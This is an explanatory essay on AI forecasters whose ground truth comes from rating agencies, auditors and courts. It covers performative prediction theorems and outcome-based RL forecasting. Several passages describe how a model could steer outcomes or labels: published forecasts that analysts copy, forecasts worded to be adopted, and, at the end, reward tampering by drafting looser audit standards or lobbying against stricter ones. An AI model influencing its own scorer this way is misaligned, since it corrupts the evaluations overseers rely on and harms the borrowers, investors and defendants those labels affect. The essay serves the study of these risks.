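# When an AI can influence the institutions that define its ground truth

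## How institutions produce labels and how an AI system can affect them

To train or grade a machine learning model, developers compare its outputs with answers called ground truth. For a sum or a photograph of a cat, the ground truth is easy to get and nobody disputes it. For many questions in business and government, the answer comes from an institution: a rating agency judges how creditworthy a company is, an auditor judges whether its accounts are fair, and a court decides whether a defendant is guilty. These answers are institutional labels. Each label is meant to track an underlying fact, such as the company's ability to pay its debts or whether the defendant committed the act.

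A label can differ from the facts because evidence is missing or the institution made a mistake. An AI system's forecasts can also cause a difference, because some of the people who read and act on them work for the institution that will later produce the label. Other people's actions can change the outcome itself. A good score may therefore mean that the system predicted well, or that its forecasts changed the outcome or the label.

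### How a rating, an audit opinion and a verdict come about

S&P Global Ratings (2023), one of the largest rating agencies, describes how it rates US public borrowers such as cities, hospitals and universities. The borrower usually asks for the rating. At least two analysts collect its latest audit, budget and financial plans, and question its managers for about an hour. They then present the case to a closed committee of analysts, and the lead analyst recommends a rating. The committee decides by majority vote and can choose a different rating. The borrower gets at least two hours to check the draft report for factual errors. It can appeal a change of rating if it thinks the agency misapplied its criteria or if it has materially new information, but it can't appeal other decisions. The appeal committee's decision is generally final.

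The issuer or underwriter of the debt normally pays the fee. An agency may therefore rate generously to keep a client, a potential conflict of interest that the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warns investors about in its *Updated Investor Bulletin*. The law requires registered agencies to disclose and manage such conflicts, but it bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

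Under *AS 3101*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, a company's management is responsible for its financial statements. The auditor gives an opinion on them after work meant to provide "reasonable assurance" that they contain no material misstatement. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, the auditor may give a qualified opinion, which states reservations, either because the accounts depart materially from accounting principles or because the auditor could not get enough evidence. A model that learns to predict qualified opinions is therefore learning about both bad accounts and insufficient evidence. The company pays its auditor. It cannot appeal the opinion, but it can argue before the auditor signs and hire a different firm afterwards.

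The way courts reach criminal verdicts varies from country to country. In a common-law trial, a jury or a judge decides based on the admissible evidence. Elsewhere, professional judges often decide, sometimes together with lay members. The state pays the judge and the prosecutor. A convicted defendant can usually appeal to a higher court, but in the United States the prosecution generally cannot appeal an acquittal.

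A verdict also creates a legal status. A conviction makes even an innocent defendant a convicted offender until a higher court overturns it. It cannot change whether she committed the act. Anyone scoring forecasts can therefore use the verdict to settle "Will the court convict?", but the verdict may be the wrong answer to "Did she do it?"

Credit ratings are similarly ambiguous, although they are more openly guesses. S&P calls its ratings statements of opinion and "not statements of fact". The SEC notes that there is no agreed way to measure their accuracy, and that corporate bonds have historically defaulted more often than municipal bonds with the same rating.

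### Training on resolved events

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its better outputs. It has worked especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer immediately. Developers can also check answers against real events, but they have to wait. A developer can ask a model in March whether something will happen by June, and then set the reward by how close the forecast was to the outcome. Such questions never run out, and the developer doesn't have to pay annotators.

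In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, where people bet money on events. They gave the model each question with news headlines from before a chosen date. The model answered with a probability p, and its reward was −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average of (p − y)² over many questions is the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for one who always answers 50%.

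After further training on roughly 100,000 questions written by software, the best version of the model scored 0.190 on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, where lower is better. Before this training, the model scored 0.215. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model from 2024, scored 0.202. Polymarket's own prices were still well ahead at 0.151. In a simulation, the trained model also made $52 on $433 of bets. Each bet was for one share at a recorded price, with a cent added for costs, so the model could not move the market. A system that traded large sums on the real market could move its prices.

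In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) automated the labelling as well. Their software generates questions from news published before a cutoff date, and a second language model, which is not updated during training, labels the outcomes using later news. The reward is the log score, y·log(p) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p), which penalises confident mistakes very heavily. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 of these questions and tested it on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Training improved its Brier score by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, and halved its calibration error, the gap between the probabilities it gave and how often the events occurred. The trained model also outperformed a model seven times its size.

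Their case for the method assumes that many processes "resolve to objective outcomes that are independent of the model". Their examples are the conclusion of an election and the decision in a court case.

Turtel and colleagues assume that the answers are independent of the model's forecasts. This holds in their experiment, because they trained on events that were already over and the model that decided the answers never saw the forecasts. It may not hold in deployment, where they say they did not evaluate feedback loops. Once lawyers, voters or traders read the forecasts, whether the answers are still independent is an empirical question about how those people, and the institution that issues the answers, behave.

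*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a live system that trains models daily, is closer to that situation. At 20:00 each day, the software gives an agent questions drawn from a pool of 72 websites (500 a day in the experiments). The agent has to search the web at least once before it gives a probability. At 20:30 the next evening, the software looks up the answers on the source websites, computes the same squared-error reward and updates the model. Three small open models improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration over eight days of training.

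Han and colleagues discarded the questions that had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, about 36% on average. So the ground truth here is, strictly speaking, what a particular website had published by half past eight. Such a website is called a resolution source, which is the named body, document or instrument whose statement settles a forecast or a bet.

The *FutureWorld* agents probably didn't influence anything, since they could only search and their forecasts were only stored. Still, the order of events now permits influence, because the model makes its forecast before the outcome exists and its reward then depends on that outcome. To affect the outcome, the agents would also need a way to act, such as an audience or a trading account. How much that would matter depends on the question. One *FutureWorld* question asked about the next day's highest temperature in Dallas, which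 no forecast will change. Another listed words that Google might say on its next earnings call, and a single speaker who had seen the forecast could decide the answer.

### Labels some distance from the fact

In much of this work, the "outcome" label is only an indirect measure of what happened. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict which of the risks that US companies describe in their official filings will come true. A risk counts as having come true when the company discloses this in a later filing. If the company says nothing, the label is 0, the same as if nothing had happened. The trained model about matched GPT-5 on Brier score (0.198 against 0.199) and was much better calibrated. Its score would look the same whether it had learned to predict trouble or to predict which companies disclose it.

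*CreditXAI* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a team of AI agents that rates companies, using "ground-truth ratings from major agencies" as the correct answers. The full system agreed with the agencies 73% of the time. Much of that agreement depended on giving the agents past financial statements and past ratings. Without this history, the accuracy of the agent that combines business and financial risk fell from 71% to 32%. It is sensible to use this history to judge a borrower, but it also helps in guessing an agency's next rating, and measuring agreement with the agency cannot separate the two skills.

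Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained a model with reinforcement learning on Chinese criminal cases. The reward depends partly on whether the model names the statutes and charges in the recorded judgment, partly on how close its sentence comes to the recorded one, and partly on whether its reasoning is complete and consistent. If a court convicted the wrong person, the model would earn the first two parts of the reward by agreeing with the judgment.

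*AuditFraudBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot misleading financial accounts. It draws on restated filings and SEC enforcement releases, so its examples don't include fraud that no one caught.

Some researchers avoid training on final outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better learning when the ground truth is prices from heavily traded prediction markets, because a single outcome depends so much on luck. Using prices removes that noise, but traders can move a price, so it may be easier to influence than the event. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) had another model grade the forecaster's research and reasoning without knowing the outcome. They still measured success on resolved questions, and one of their models scored 0.147 on a set of Polymarket questions, against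 0.134 for the market. The supply of outcome-based training material also keeps growing. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) packages 1,568 resolved Polymarket events with 18.8 million dated news articles, so that developers can replay past events without waiting for new ones.

### Four routes of influence

A system can affect its own ground truth most directly by changing the underlying fact. Suppose lenders read the system's forecast that a company is in trouble and raise the company's interest rate. The company then has less cash and becomes a worse risk. If a rating agency downgrades it, the downgrade and the forecast are both correct, but the forecast helped cause the trouble it predicted.

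An AI system can also change the evidence an institution sees without changing the underlying fact. Rating agencies are exposed to this. S&P, for example, says that it does not audit the information it receives and accepts no duty to verify it. It asks for the borrower's latest audit, but an audit starts from accounts that management prepared. An AI system that helps draft those accounts, or the company's public filings, could therefore influence the rating. The influence is more direct for the labels in *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*, because the company's filing decides the answer.

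A company can replace its auditor, a litigant can sometimes choose the court, and an industry can lobby for softer criteria. An AI system that advises on any of these choices, or makes them as an agent, affects who issues the label and by what standard. Agencies and courts have defences, such as S&P's limit on how long one analyst can lead on the same borrower, but they were designed with human pressure in mind. In an automated pipeline, the judge may be a language model, and anyone who can edit its instructions can change the rules it applies.

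Finally, the institution can adopt the model's output as its own, even if nobody intends any harm. An analyst who is short of time may copy the forecast, or a court or audit firm may build a similar model into its work. The more closely the label follows the model's output, the less useful it is for finding the model's mistakes. If the institution copied every output, the model would get a perfect score however bad it was.

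### Twenty firms

In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of company earnings calls and estimated each company's risk of a credit rating downgrade. The estimates helped predict which companies S&P downgraded within twelve months. The study used past calls, so S&P's analysts could not have been reacting to the estimates.

Suppose a model flags 20 firms as likely to be downgraded in the coming year. If its owner keeps the list private, the agency downgrades 10 of them, so the model's precision, the share of flagged firms that the agency downgrades, is 50%. If the owner publishes the list, the agency downgrades 16, including the same 10. It downgrades four of the other six because lenders read the list and charge them more for credit, which weakens them. The last two are as sound as before, but the agency's analysts copy the forecast.

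Precision has risen from 50% to 80% with no improvement in the ability to predict downgrades. Of the 30 extra points, 20 come from a change in the underlying fact and 10 from a change in the label alone. An evaluator who sees only the published list and the 16 downgrades cannot work this out. Checking the firms' finances would expose the two copied downgrades at first, but if those downgrades raise the two firms' borrowing costs, the firms may also weaken, which would make the agency's mistake look correct. The other four downgrades would pass the check because those firms really are in trouble. To identify these four, the evaluator would need to know what would have happened if the list had stayed private.

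In the same example, suppose the model gives each of the 20 firms an 80% chance of a downgrade. If the list is private, half the forecasts miss by 0.2 and half by 0.8, so the Brier score is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get for the honest forecast of 50%. If the list is public, 80% of the firms are downgraded and the score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which is better than 0.25. A reward based on the published run would therefore unintentionally favour the alarming forecast over the honest one.

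Publication can also lower the model's score. If the flagged firms had responded to the warning by raising new capital, perhaps only 6 would have failed, and the model would have scored worse because its warning was useful.

### Three related ideas

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished between private and public predictions in 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount. The modern term, performative prediction, means prediction that changes the outcome it is meant to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways for a model to do well under this condition: learning, which means fitting the world as it stands, and steering, which means moving the world to where the model's errors are smaller. (Whether retraining such a model settles down, and whether it settles on the best available model, are mathematical questions.)

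Reward tampering occurs when an agent inappropriately influences the process that determines its reward. It takes several forms, depending on which part of the process the agent influences. Reflexivity, a term from finance, means that market participants' beliefs affect the conditions those beliefs are about, and the conditions also affect the beliefs.

These ideas overlap but have different requirements. Performative prediction requires only a forecast that has an effect, which can be harmless or even welcome, as when a flood warning leads people to evacuate a town. Reward tampering, unlike performative prediction, requires the model to have a reward, and calling the influence "inappropriate" requires a judgment about which influence is legitimate. Reward tampering can also leave the predicted event unchanged, as when an agent edits the file that records the answers. Reflexivity can occur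 without a model or a scorer, for example through a rumour among lenders.

In the example, lenders believed four firms were weak and charged them higher rates, which weakened them. This is reflexivity, and it is also performative prediction because the lenders' belief came from a published forecast. The two copied downgrades are also performative if the model was forecasting the rating. It is harder to say whether they amount to reward tampering. Most people would probably say no if the model merely published a list and lazy analysts copied it. The case for yes is much stronger if training had taught the model to word its forecasts so that analysts would copy them, though the 16 downgrades would look exactly the same in both cases.

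## Theorems about models whose predictions change their own targets

In the example of the 20 firms, publishing the list changed what happened to six of them. Economists worried about this effect long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. For example, if a respected institute forecasts a wheat shortage, farmers may plant more and prevent it. Morgenstern thought the problem affected all predictions about society, but not predictions of natural events.

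Two papers from 1954 showed that a public forecast can still come true even when it influences the outcome, if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied elections, where a forecast can help the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the one who is behind (an underdog effect).

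The proof is short when the outcome is a number between 0 and 1. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows if someone publishes the forecast ŷ. The forecast is correct if R(ŷ) = ŷ. The outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. So if R is continuous, the outcome must equal the forecast for at least one value of ŷ, and that forecast is correct.

Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and she gains 0.2 points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. If a pollster publishes 52%, she gets 52.4% and the forecast is wrong. If the pollster publishes 52.5%, she gets exactly that.

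Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that this argument doesn't help anyone find the correct forecast. There may also be more than one correct forecast. A bank might survive if everyone expects it to survive and fail if everyone expects it to fail. Either forecast would then be correct, and the forecaster would determine whether the bank survives by choosing between them.

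### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the question into machine learning in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. Unlike in the 1954 setting, a model makes a separate forecast for each person or company, and those people and companies may respond by changing their characteristics as well as their outcomes.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, a list of numbers written θ. The loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model does on one case z, such as one company's accounts and whether the agency downgraded it. In ordinary machine learning, the cases come from a fixed distribution, and training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. Their distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of cases that appears once someone deploys the model with parameters θ.

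The distribution map combines every route of influence, so the theorems apply equally whether the underlying fact changes or only the label does. A developer cannot use them to determine which has occurred.

A model's performative risk is its average loss on the cases that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The model θ appears twice because it makes the forecasts and affects the cases. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any available model. A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss on the data its own use produces, so a developer who retrains on those data gets the same model.

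Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer only has to retrain on the current data and see whether the model changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, she would have to know how well every other model would do on the data that its own deployment would produce. She doesn't have that data unless she deploys those models or knows the distribution map.

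### A small rating model

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their example also works as a rating model. Suppose every company has either weak or strong accounts. If nobody publishes forecasts, the agency downgrades 70% of the weak companies and 30% of the strong ones within a year. The model has one parameter: it forecasts a probability of 0.5 + θ for weak companies and 0.5 − θ for strong ones. Publication pulls the outcomes towards the forecasts, so that the actual probability of a downgrade is

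0.5 + μ + εθ for weak companies, and 0.5 − μ − εθ for strong ones.

Here μ = 0.2 is how much the accounts matter by themselves, and ε = 0.2 is the strength of the feedback. The loss is the squared error, so the performative risk is the model's Brier score after publication. It equals 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², or 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ².

| Model | θ | Forecast for a weak company | Weak companies downgraded | Performative risk |
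|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, trained before any publication: μ | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable: μ/(1 − ε) | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal: μ/(1 − 2ε) | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The static model was accurate on the old data, but publishing it raises the downgrade rate to 74%. If the developer retrains on the new data, θ becomes 0.24. The next rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496, and the model settles at the stable value of 0.25, where forecasts and outcomes agree.

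The optimal model has a lower expected squared error than the stable one, although its forecasts are further from the true probabilities. If a model forecasts p and the true probability is q, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (q − p)². The first term is the uncertainty in the outcome itself, which shrinks as q moves towards 0 or 1. The second is the calibration error. For the stable model the terms are 0.1875 and 0, and for the optimal model they are about 0.179 and 0.004. The optimal model's forecasts are more extreme than the true probabilities, but they push those probabilities closer to 0 or 1, and the resulting drop in uncertainty is larger than the calibration error. An honest forecast is certain to minimise expected squared error only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome.

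In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the optimal model is worse at learning than the stable model but better at steering. On the data that the stable model produces, the optimal model would score 0.194, which is worse than the stable model's 0.1875. Deploying the optimal model then changes the data and lowers its score by 0.011. A firm's performative power is how much it can change people's behaviour in this way. Of 1,000 weak companies, about 767 get a downgrade under the optimal model, 750 under the stable model and 700 with no published forecasts.

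Ordinary retraining would undo the exaggeration. A developer who started from the optimal model and kept retraining would get θ = 0.267, then 0.253, and eventually settle at 0.25. To stay at the optimum, she would have to keep a model that is visibly miscalibrated on her latest data.

Retraining also removes the evidence of influence. When the static model forecasts 70% and the agency downgrades 74%, someone might notice the gap and ask whether publication caused it. The stable model leaves no such gap, although the influence has grown from four points to five.

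A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely, as when companies respond to a warning by raising capital. With ε = −0.2, the stable model forecasts a 66.7% chance of a downgrade for weak companies, and 66.7% of them are downgraded. The optimal model forecasts 64.3%, but 67.1% are downgraded. It understates the risk because a higher forecast would prevent more downgrades and make the outcomes harder to predict.

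### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity, ε, bounds how far the data move when the model changes. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if the distance between the data distributions that any two models produce is at most ε times the distance between the models' parameters. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of earth and takes the least work (mass times distance) needed to turn one pile into the other.

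The other two symbols describe the loss. Training follows the gradient, which is the direction and steepness of the loss at the current parameters. The smoothness, β, limits how much the gradient changes when a data point moves by one unit. The strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss. The loss must be shaped like a bowl, and a larger γ means a steeper bowl whose lowest point moves less when the data changes. In the rating example, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The actual ε is 0.2, well below that limit.

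The proof compares two models that are a distance r apart, each retrained on the data it produces. The two sets of data are at most εr apart, so the average gradients on them differ by at most βεr. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature γ, a gradient difference of that size moves the lowest point by at most βεr/γ, so the retrained models are at most (εβ/γ)r apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round shrinks the distance by at least that factor, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point.

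The factor also determines how fast retraining converges. With a factor of 0.2, as in the rating example, three rounds of retraining cut the distance to the stable model to less than a hundredth of what it was. With a factor of 0.9, the same reduction takes 44 rounds. That may be fine for a website that retrains every night, but a model retrained on yearly ratings or audit opinions would need 44 years.

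Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose the loss is βyθ, which is linear in θ rather than bowl-shaped, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is always εθ. The stable model is θ = 0. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, y is positive, so retraining moves θ to −1. Then y is negative, so the next round moves θ to 1. The model alternates between these two extremes forever, however small ε is.

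If the response jumps, there may be no stable model. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This could happen if a government rescues a bank whenever the published probability of failure is at least 50%, so that the bank fails only if the forecast is below 50%. No forecast matches the outcome it causes, and a developer who retrains on the latest outcome alternates between forecasts of 0% and 100%. The optimal model forecasts exactly 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25.

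### When the stable model is the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues also bounded the distance between the two kinds of solution. Every stable model θ_PS and every optimal model θ_PO satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ,

where L_z is the most that the loss on a data point can change when the point moves by one unit. If feedback is weak and the loss is steeply curved, the two models are close together, and a developer who retrains until nothing changes ends up near the optimum. In the rating example, with θ between −0.5 and 0.5 so that every forecast is a valid probability, L_z is 1 and the bound is 0.2. The true distance is 0.083.

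Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the bound can also be too loose to be informative, and that the stable model can have the highest performative risk of all. In their counterexample, the data point z equals εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Each round of retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ, so θ converges to 0 if ε is below γ/β. But the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ², which is negative for every θ other than 0 if ε is above γ/(2β). When ε lies between these two thresholds, retraining therefore converges to the worst available model. The gap between it and the best model grows without limit as larger values of θ are allowed.

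The same thing can happen in the rating model. Suppose it sorts companies by an irrelevant trait, such as whether their names begin with a letter from the first or second half of the alphabet, so that μ = 0, and that people react strongly to its forecasts, with ε = 0.8. Retraining leads to θ = 0, which gives every company a 50% chance of a downgrade. The performative risk is then 0.25, the highest possible in this example. An optimal model forecasts a downgrade with 100% probability for every company in the first half of the alphabet and 0% for the others. After people react, 90% of these forecasts come true, and the performative risk is 0.10.

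The second model scores far better, even though it contains no knowledge about credit and the first model correctly ignores the alphabet. In these theorems, "optimal" means only that the model scores well after everyone has reacted to it.

Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their views, and recommend minimizing the performative risk directly. They prove that, under an extra condition on the distribution map, the performative risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), which makes its minimum much easier to find. For some simple kinds of response, it can be convex no matter how strong the feedback is. One of their methods estimates the distribution map from trial deployments, then chooses the model that would do best under that estimate.

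This is sensible advice for someone who predicts traffic and wants the predictions to hold once drivers have seen them. If the ground truth is a label set by an institution, the same method involves learning how the institution reacts to forecasts and choosing forecasts for the reaction they will get. A developer could do this without meaning to. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyse a method that deploys two slightly different versions of a model, compares their scores and moves the parameters towards the better one. They suggest giving each version to half the population, as companies commonly do when they test product changes.

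### Calibration does not rule out influence

The stable rating model was perfectly calibrated, but Perdomo's 2025 results suggest that good calibration may not be a reliable sign of an honest forecaster.

He first proved that calibrated forecasts are always attainable, however people react to them, as long as the forecasts can affect outcomes but not the model's features. Calibration here means that the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero for every test function c in a chosen collection, where x is the features, p the forecast and y the outcome. If c is always 1, the forecasts only have to be right on average. Adding test functions makes the standard stricter, because the forecasts must also be right on average within each group of companies and at each level of the forecast.

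The method starts with an existing type of algorithm that makes forecasts one at a time and stays calibrated even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A population that reacts to forecasts is no harder to predict than such an opponent. The developer runs the algorithm for n rounds, keeps every forecasting rule it used, and then picks one at random for each new case. The calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Unlike the 1954 proof, this method doesn't assume continuity, and it gives a practical procedure.

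He then showed that such forecasts may be worth little. Suppose the probability of an event is p + 0.01 if the published forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No fixed forecast is exactly right. But if a forecaster chooses at random between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it, the event happens half the time, as forecast, and the forecasts pass every test that varies continuously with the forecast, to any desired accuracy.

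These forecasts explain none of the variation in the outcomes. Their squared error is about 0.25, the same as forecasting 0.5 for a fair coin, and no fixed forecast has a higher performative risk. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have had an error of only 0.01, because the forecast almost completely determines the event's probability. Someone who looked only at the forecasts and outcomes would see a calibrated forecaster and what looks like pure chance, and might conclude, as Perdomo remarks, that the forecaster "is not influencing the data at all".

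Perdomo also proved that, for yes/no outcomes and squared error, forecasts calibrated against a suitable collection of tests are performatively stable. So calibration, like stability, is measured on data that the model has already helped to produce. As with the 20 firms, detecting the model's influence requires comparing outcomes under it with outcomes under a different model or no model.

### Strong feedback

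The original convergence theorem doesn't cover strong feedback, which several papers from 2026 address. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a stable model becomes intractable almost as soon as εβ/γ passes 1. The problem is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and computer scientists doubt that an efficient algorithm exists. This holds even if the loss is a simple quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, any method based on retraining needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially. A better training procedure therefore probably can't fix the failure of retraining in every case above the threshold.

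One way around this is to let the developer choose at random from several models for each prediction, as Farina and Perdomo (2026) do in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They proved that stable mixtures can always be found, without assuming anything about how people respond.

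Their proof uses regret, which is how much more loss a sequence of models has incurred than the best single model would have incurred on the same data. A "no-regret" algorithm keeps the average regret per round close to zero in the long run, even if an opponent chooses the data after seeing each model. A population that reacts to each model is one such opponent, as in Perdomo's calibration result. The average regret equals how far the mixture of all the models is from being stable, apart from sampling error that averages out.

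In the bank example, which has no single stable model, a developer could retrain on all past outcomes instead of only the latest one. Over a series of similar banks, her forecasts would approach 50%, sometimes just below it and sometimes exactly at it. About half the banks would fail, and no fixed forecast would have done better on those outcomes.

But deploying many models is expensive. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduced the number needed to about d·log(1/a), where d is the number of parameters and a is the permitted distance from perfect stability. With the earlier method, the number grew as a power of 1/a. They also proved that the new number can hardly be reduced further when a is small. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single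 stable model.

These results don't carry over easily to large language models. The efficient methods rely on a convex loss, and the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. The number of deployments required also grows with the number of parameters, d, so the 14-billion-parameter forecaster trained on Polymarket questions would need billions of deployments.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that the average outcome is a·s(x) + b·h(x), where h(x) is the published forecast and s(x) is a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model, such as the real quality of a product. If training includes a penalty of strength δ on large forecasts, each round of retraining replaces the old forecast h with (a·s + b·h)/(1 + δ). Repeated retraining converges to a·s/(1 + δ − b) whenever b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. The developer can therefore make retraining converge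 for any feedback strength b by choosing a large enough penalty.

The resulting model ranks cases correctly but gets the sizes wrong. With a = 1, b = 3 and δ = 6, for example, it converges to a quarter of the stable signal. Omitting the penalty may be worse. With the same a and b, the stable model is then −s/2, which ranks everything backwards. Publishing those forecasts would produce outcomes of s − 3s/2 = −s/2, exactly as forecast.

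Correct ranking would be useful for credit ratings, which are mainly meant to rank borrowers. But Hardt's result guarantees it only if b is the same for every borrower. If forecasts affect companies that need to refinance soon more than companies with plenty of cash, retraining may still converge but rank some companies incorrectly.

Hardt also found a way to measure feedback. In the rating example, retraining moved θ from 0.2 to 0.24 and then to 0.248. The second step (0.008) divided by the first (0.04) is 0.2, the value of ε. So a developer who keeps three successive models and knows the penalty can estimate how strongly her forecasts affect the outcomes, and what the outcomes would be without them. A calibration test cannot supply this evidence. The estimate depends on the response being linear and staying the same from one round to the next, and in practice random variation in the data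 would make it less precise.

### Do institutions fit the assumptions?

The original theorem requires a response without jumps, but institutions often act on thresholds. An auditor's opinion is either qualified or not, and a court either convicts or acquits. Credit ratings move in steps, and some loan contracts let lenders demand early repayment if a rating falls below a certain grade, which can itself cause a default. In their paper on online algorithms, Farina and Perdomo give the example of Wisconsin public schools, which offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that cut-off. They conclude that such thresholds make the distribution map discontinuous, so the early theorems don't apply.

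That conclusion is right for a single forecast, such as one about a particular trial or a country's credit rating, but too strong for large groups. If 1,000 companies have forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, shifting every forecast by 0.01 moves only about ten of them across a given threshold, so the total changes gradually. If 300 companies are within 0.01 of the threshold, the same shift could change the outcome for all 300. The response may still be continuous, but ε would be large, and the condition ε < γ/β could easily fail.

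The theorem also assumes that the distribution map stays the same over time, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. But rating agencies revise their criteria, legislatures change the law, and auditors adopt new standards. Lee and Zrnic model this by splitting the data at each time into two parts. A share 1 − α responds to the model, and a share α comes from a process that the model can't affect but that may change on its own.

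The independent share weakens the feedback, since the factor εβ/γ becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ, so retraining converges under a looser condition. But the stable model now moves whenever the independent process changes, and retraining always lags behind it. Lee and Zrnic proved that the total extra loss from this lag is at most proportional to the model's initial distance from the stable model plus the total distance the stable model moves. A developer has time to catch up if an agency revises its criteria every few years, but may not if the agency changes them continually.

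In an experiment using data on 30,000 credit card holders, simulated borrowers changed some of their characteristics to get a better score. Retraining worked better when more of the data was independent of the model, provided that part stayed the same, but worse when that part changed at random every round. This suggests that an institution's independence from the model makes its labels easier to learn only if the institution's own methods are consistent.

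An institution may also change its methods because of the model, for example by relying on the model more as its reputation grows. The independent part of Lee and Zrnic's model excludes this. Farina and Perdomo allow the data to depend in any way on all past models, and show that no-regret algorithms still do as well, on average, as any fixed model would have done on the data that appeared. This is a weak guarantee, because a different model might have produced quite different data.

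In the rating example, suppose the agency would downgrade 70% of the weak companies on its own judgment, but now gives weight c to the model's forecast and 1 − c to that judgment, with c rising as it relies more on the model. A model that forecasts 70% is stable for every c below 1, and its forecasts match the outcomes whether the agency ignores it or gives it 90% of the weight. If c reaches 1, every model is stable, because the agency downgrades whatever share the model forecasts.

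The optimal model changes much sooner. Once c reaches 0.375, the best-scoring model forecasts with certainty that every weak company will be downgraded and no strong one will. If c is 0.6, the agency downgrades 88% of the weak companies under this model, and the performative risk is 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the model that agrees with the agency's own judgment.

When c is high, errors are harder to see and slow to correct, even if the developer only retrains and never tries to steer. Suppose c is 0.9 and the model forecasts 80% for weak companies, which is ten points too high. The agency then downgrades 79% of them, so the error looks like one point. Each retraining removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so it would take 44 rounds to reduce the original ten points to less than a tenth of a point.

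## Formal models of an agent's incentive to influence its scorer

The theorems on performative prediction combine every route of influence in the distribution map. Another group of models represents these routes separately. Researchers use these models to identify which parts of the world an agent, a system that chooses actions to get a high reward, would gain from influencing.

### Tampering with the standard, the auditor or the ledger

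Suppose a company uses an AI system to prepare its accounts, and the developer rewards the system whenever the auditor gives a clean opinion (one without reservations). The reward function is whatever turns information about the accounts into a reward, so it includes the audit standards and the auditor who applies them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways an agent can interfere with such a process.

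The agent can change the reward function directly. It might edit the code that calculates the reward or, in an audit, get someone to rewrite the standards. An AI system that helped draft a looser standard would earn more reward without improving any accounts. So would one that lobbied against a stricter standard, which also counts as tampering because it blocks a correction.

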